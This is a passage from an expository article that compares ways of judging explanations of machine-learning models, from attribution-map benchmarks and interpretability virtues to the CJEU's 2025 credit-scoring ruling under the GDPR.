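| Integrated Gradients | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| RISE | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Gradient × input | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

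Grad-CAM came first on one network and well behind Integrated Gradients on the other two. The fall from 0.86 to 0.66 is unlikely to be due to chance, since retraining the networks changed the mean score by at most 0.04 for the two methods that Hesse and colleagues checked. BagNet, a network that evaluates small patches of the image separately and adds up the results, had the highest mean in the study, 0.90. Its computation already has the form of an attribution map, so the map leaves out less of it.

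Other researchers' comparisons also produce conflicting rankings, even when they measure only truthfulness. Integrated Gradients, the best general-purpose method on the bird pictures, did no better than random rankings in Hooker and colleagues' retraining test. Cai and colleagues' 2025 version of that test gave mixed results. Picard and colleagues' 2025 deletion tests gave conflicting results, and the 2026 studies of language models' self-explanations reached different conclusions about whether these help observers at all. A ranking from one model may not carry over to another, so someone choosing a method should test the candidates on the model they want to explain.

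### Judging a linear model by definition

Mucsányi and colleagues assess a sparse linear model (one with only a few features) against their list of properties without needing an experiment. They judge it sound and general by definition, for the reasons given earlier. Its simplicity depends on the number of features, and its relevance depends on the user's goal. It isn't social unless someone adds, for example, a chatbot that answers questions about it.

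One suggested way to make an explanation contrastive is to leave out a feature and see how the output changes. This produces a counterfactual but does not select a foil, so someone still has to decide which two outputs to compare.

Readers can misinterpret even a sound model if they confuse a feature's contribution with its weight. For an applicant with an average income, income contributes 2 × 0 = 0 to the approve score, but an extra 10,000 euros would add 2. The weight is a fair measure of a feature's overall importance only if the features are uncorrelated and on the same scale. If the bank recorded income in euros rather than tens of thousands of euros, the weight would shrink from 2 to 0.0002 without changing any decision.

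This favourable verdict applies only when the linear model itself makes the decisions. Mucsányi and colleagues describe a trade-off between soundness and how easy the explanation is to understand when a linear model imitates a neural network. A method can approximate the whole network near one input, as LIME does, or a few of its layers for all inputs, as Grad-CAM does. They consider it impossible to approximate the whole network faithfully for all inputs. So a readable explanation of a complex model usually has to give up some truthfulness or generality.

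### Virtues for explanations of a network's internal workings

Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network by identifying the parts inside it that cause its behaviour, also faces the problem of comparing explanations. Two research teams studied networks that had learned the same mathematical task and gave contradictory accounts of the mechanism, though both seemed valid. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) proposes settling such disputes with criteria from the philosophy of science.

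An explanation must first meet four conditions: it has to be about the network itself, refer to things that really exist inside it, trace causes step by step, and make predictions that could turn out false. Explanations that qualify can then be compared by their virtues, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider three the most important:

- Simplicity, which they measure by the number of things the explanation refers to, the length of its description, or the length of the shortest program that could produce it.
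- Fruitfulness, which is how well it predicts data that nobody had when they devised it.
- Being hard to vary, which means that no small change to the explanation would improve its balance of accuracy and simplicity.

The causal condition is important because it excludes explanations such as the earlier rule that used district in place of income, which was just as simple and fitted all 100 decisions.

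Two further virtues, co-explanation and unification, correspond to generality. For an explanation E,

co-explanation = log P(all the observations | E) − Σ log P(each observation | E)

Unification is the average co-explanation over the data that might have occurred. Suppose an auditor knows that two applicants have identical features, but not what those features are, and E is the explanation that the model's decision depends only on the features. If the auditor thinks each applicant has a 50% chance of rejection, then under E the chance that the model rejects both is also 50%, compared with 25% if the decisions were independent. The co-explanation of two rejections is log(0.5/0.25) = log 2, because E accounts for the agreement between the decisions.

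However, the formula measures only part of generality. If the auditor has the features of all 100 applicants and the loan model's three formulas, each decision has a probability of 1, and so does the full set of decisions. Co-explanation is then 0, even though this is the best possible explanation and covers all 100 cases. An explanation scores well by connecting observations that it can't predict individually.

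Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply the framework to four methods:

- **Clustering** sorts inputs or internal activity into groups and treats a typical member as a guide to the rest. It is testable and can be made as simple as the user likes, but it does not identify causes and is usually inaccurate for complex models.
- **Sparse autoencoders** are networks that rewrite another network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They do well on accuracy and have some generality, because the same dictionary serves every input. But they may be too easy to vary, since researchers can enlarge the dictionary without a clear reason, and some features hardly affect the network's output.
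- **Circuits** are groups of internal components that carry out a particular task. They do well on causes and testability but badly on unification, because researchers mostly study each circuit separately.
- **Compact proofs** use an explanation to prove a minimum level of accuracy for the network. A better explanation gives a higher guaranteed minimum or a shorter proof, so the method rewards accuracy and simplicity directly. Nobody yet knows how to make it informative for much larger models.

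Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard compact proofs as promising and recommend that the field look for unifying explanations and general laws. They give reasoned judgements about how far each method takes a virtue into account, but they don't measure how much of that virtue the resulting explanations have. Their main virtues don't include contrastiveness, which may suit a scientist who wants to know how a network works in general but is a serious omission for anyone who wants to know why it gave one output rather than another.

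### Six methods side by side

The table below compares six kinds of explanation in their ordinary form. A verdict marked "by definition" follows from how the method works, one marked "measured" rests on an experiment, and one marked "judgement" rests on neither.

| Method | Contrastive? | General? | Truthful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model with few features | Yes, for any foil (by definition) | Yes, for every input (by definition) | Yes (by definition) |
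| LIME | Only if applied to a score difference (judgement) | Low, and users apply it too widely (measured) | Mixed (measured) |
| SHAP | Yes, but with background cases the user may not see (by definition) | Low (judgement) | Right about its own comparison (by definition), but a poor guide to small changes (measured) |
| Anchors | Weakly, as the rule names no foil (judgement) | Often low, but the user knows when it applies (measured) | High for outputs (measured), unclear for the computation (judgement) |
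| Counterfactual explanation | Yes, though perhaps with the wrong foil (judgement) | Very low, one case (by definition) | Yes, about the changed input (by definition) |
| Language model's self-explanation | It can name any foil, but the stated reason has had little effect in tests (measured) | Varies with the task (measured) | Often leaves out real influences (measured) |

The measured entries come from very different experiments, which earlier sections describe. The entries for anchors are based on Ribeiro and colleagues' tests, the entries for LIME on the same tests and on Slack and colleagues' attack, and the entry for SHAP on Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments. For language models, the contrast entry is based on Rastogi's study, the generality entry on Limpijankit and colleagues' study, and the truthfulness entry on Karvonen and colleagues' study.

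Because of these differences, the table can't support fine distinctions, such as whether LIME is more truthful than a language model's self-explanation. It is more useful for showing what each method lacks. A bank that uses counterfactual explanations needs another way to learn how the model treats applicants in general, and one that uses anchors needs to add a foil. The linear model does best in every column, but it is an option only for tasks that a linear model can perform.

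### Weighing the properties by purpose

Herrera cites one framework that distinguishes six audiences for explanations, from developers to society at large, and another that separates explanations used for research and debugging from those used for responsibility, law and trust. An explanation that is excellent for one audience can be nearly useless to another.

A developer looking for a fault most needs an explanation that is true to the model's computation. Plausibility can be a disadvantage, since faults often look implausible. The developer can tolerate a long or approximate explanation because they can run the model again to check it. Generality matters next, because it indicates how many other cases the fault affects. A contrast helps narrow the search, and the developer can try as many foils as they like.

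For a rejected applicant, the foil comes first, because a true explanation of why the application wasn't referred doesn't help someone who wanted it approved. The explanation must also be true, since the applicant usually can't check it and may act on it. If the applicant wants to reapply, the suggested change has to be possible. Nauta and colleagues describe measures that assign a penalty to changing each feature, which can be infinite for something like reducing one's age. Changing the applicant's past missed payments would also carry an infinite penalty. Generality matters much less to the applicant, unless the bank is likely to replace its model before they apply again.

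A regulator has to judge how the model treats everyone, so generality matters most, along with truthfulness that the company can't fake. But the regulator shouldn't measure generality only by counting cases, because a rule that covers 88 of the 100 applicants and omits the 12 rejections would miss the decisions most likely to be unlawful. The most useful contrasts are between people, such as why the model rejected one applicant and approved another who differs only in race.

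### What the law requires a person to be told

A court weighed these needs in a case from Austria. A mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract worth 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found CK's credit standing insufficient. Yet CK's credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An explanation of the score alone would therefore not have shown why someone with a good score was refused.

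Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to provide it, and the court responsible for enforcing that ruling asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what the company had to do in practice. The CJEU answered on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release that does not bind the court, summarises the answer:

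- The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how.
- It could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result.
- Merely handing over an algorithm is not enough, because it is not concise and intelligible.
- If the company thinks the information contains trade secrets, it must give that information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

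Truth is the clearest requirement. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* quotes paragraph 66 of the judgment, which entitles people to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied". A plausible account of how such systems generally work would not satisfy this, and a substitute model that reproduces most of the decisions probably wouldn't either. The heading of the CJEU's *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* also lists verification of the information's accuracy among the case's subjects.

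The court is less definite about contrast. According to the press release, information about how different data would have changed the result "could in particular be appropriate", so a counterfactual explanation appears to be one good way to meet the duty but not always required. A counterfactual alone would probably not be enough, because a rejected loan applicant who is told "You would have been approved with just over 10,000 euros more income" does not learn that the bank also used their missed payments, or how.

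The loan model's three formulas alone would probably not be enough either, though they are completely true and cover every applicant. To comply, the bank would do better to state that it used income and missed payments, describe in words how each affected the result, and say what would have led to approval. Because of the rule on trade secrets, different recipients can also get different explanations of the same decision. An authority may see the algorithm and check the bank's explanation against it, while the applicant gets a shorter explanation that they can understand and challenge.

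### Objections to a single combined score

A single score helps a bank that must choose one method, and it lets a computer search for the explanation that scores highest. Nauta and colleagues also suggest using such measures during training to make models easier to explain. But they prefer to report the properties separately, for example in a chart or on a consumer label. Hesse and colleagues report a single score but doubt that it is enough to compare methods properly.

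Any combined score depends on how the properties are weighted, and the best weights depend on the purpose. With equal weights on the three properties, Integrated Gradients averages 0.82 on the vision transformer and RISE averages 0.77. RISE scores higher on correctness but lower on the other two. It has the higher combined score if correctness gets more than about 48% of the weight and the other two properties split the rest equally. A developer could reasonably give correctness that much weight, so both rankings are defensible.

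Averaging also assumes that a number means the same thing on every scale. On the bird pictures, a correctness score of 0.5 is what guessing would achieve, and LIME's zeros stand for tests that were not run. Combining these numbers gives a result that is precise but hard to interpret.

The most serious objection is that averaging lets a method make up for false explanations by doing well on another property. Having the right foil doesn't make a false explanation any better for a rejected applicant, and may make it worse, because the applicant is more likely to act on it. Nauta and colleagues accept any trade-off between properties if researchers justify it. That seems too permissive when people can't check the explanation for themselves.

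Some methods can be compared without weighting the properties. Chefer LRP scores higher than Integrated Gradients on all three properties on the vision transformer, so anyone who cares only about those properties should prefer it, whatever their purpose. Of the other methods in that table, only RISE and Rollout beat Chefer LRP on any property, and both do so only on correctness. Readers therefore need weights only to choose among Chefer LRP, RISE and Rollout.

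When a decision affects someone's life, it makes sense to set a minimum for truthfulness before comparing anything else. The bank could check each explanation by changing the relevant entry in the application and running the model again. It would discard any explanation that predicted the wrong result, then choose among the rest based on which foil the applicant cares about and how easily they can understand the answer.
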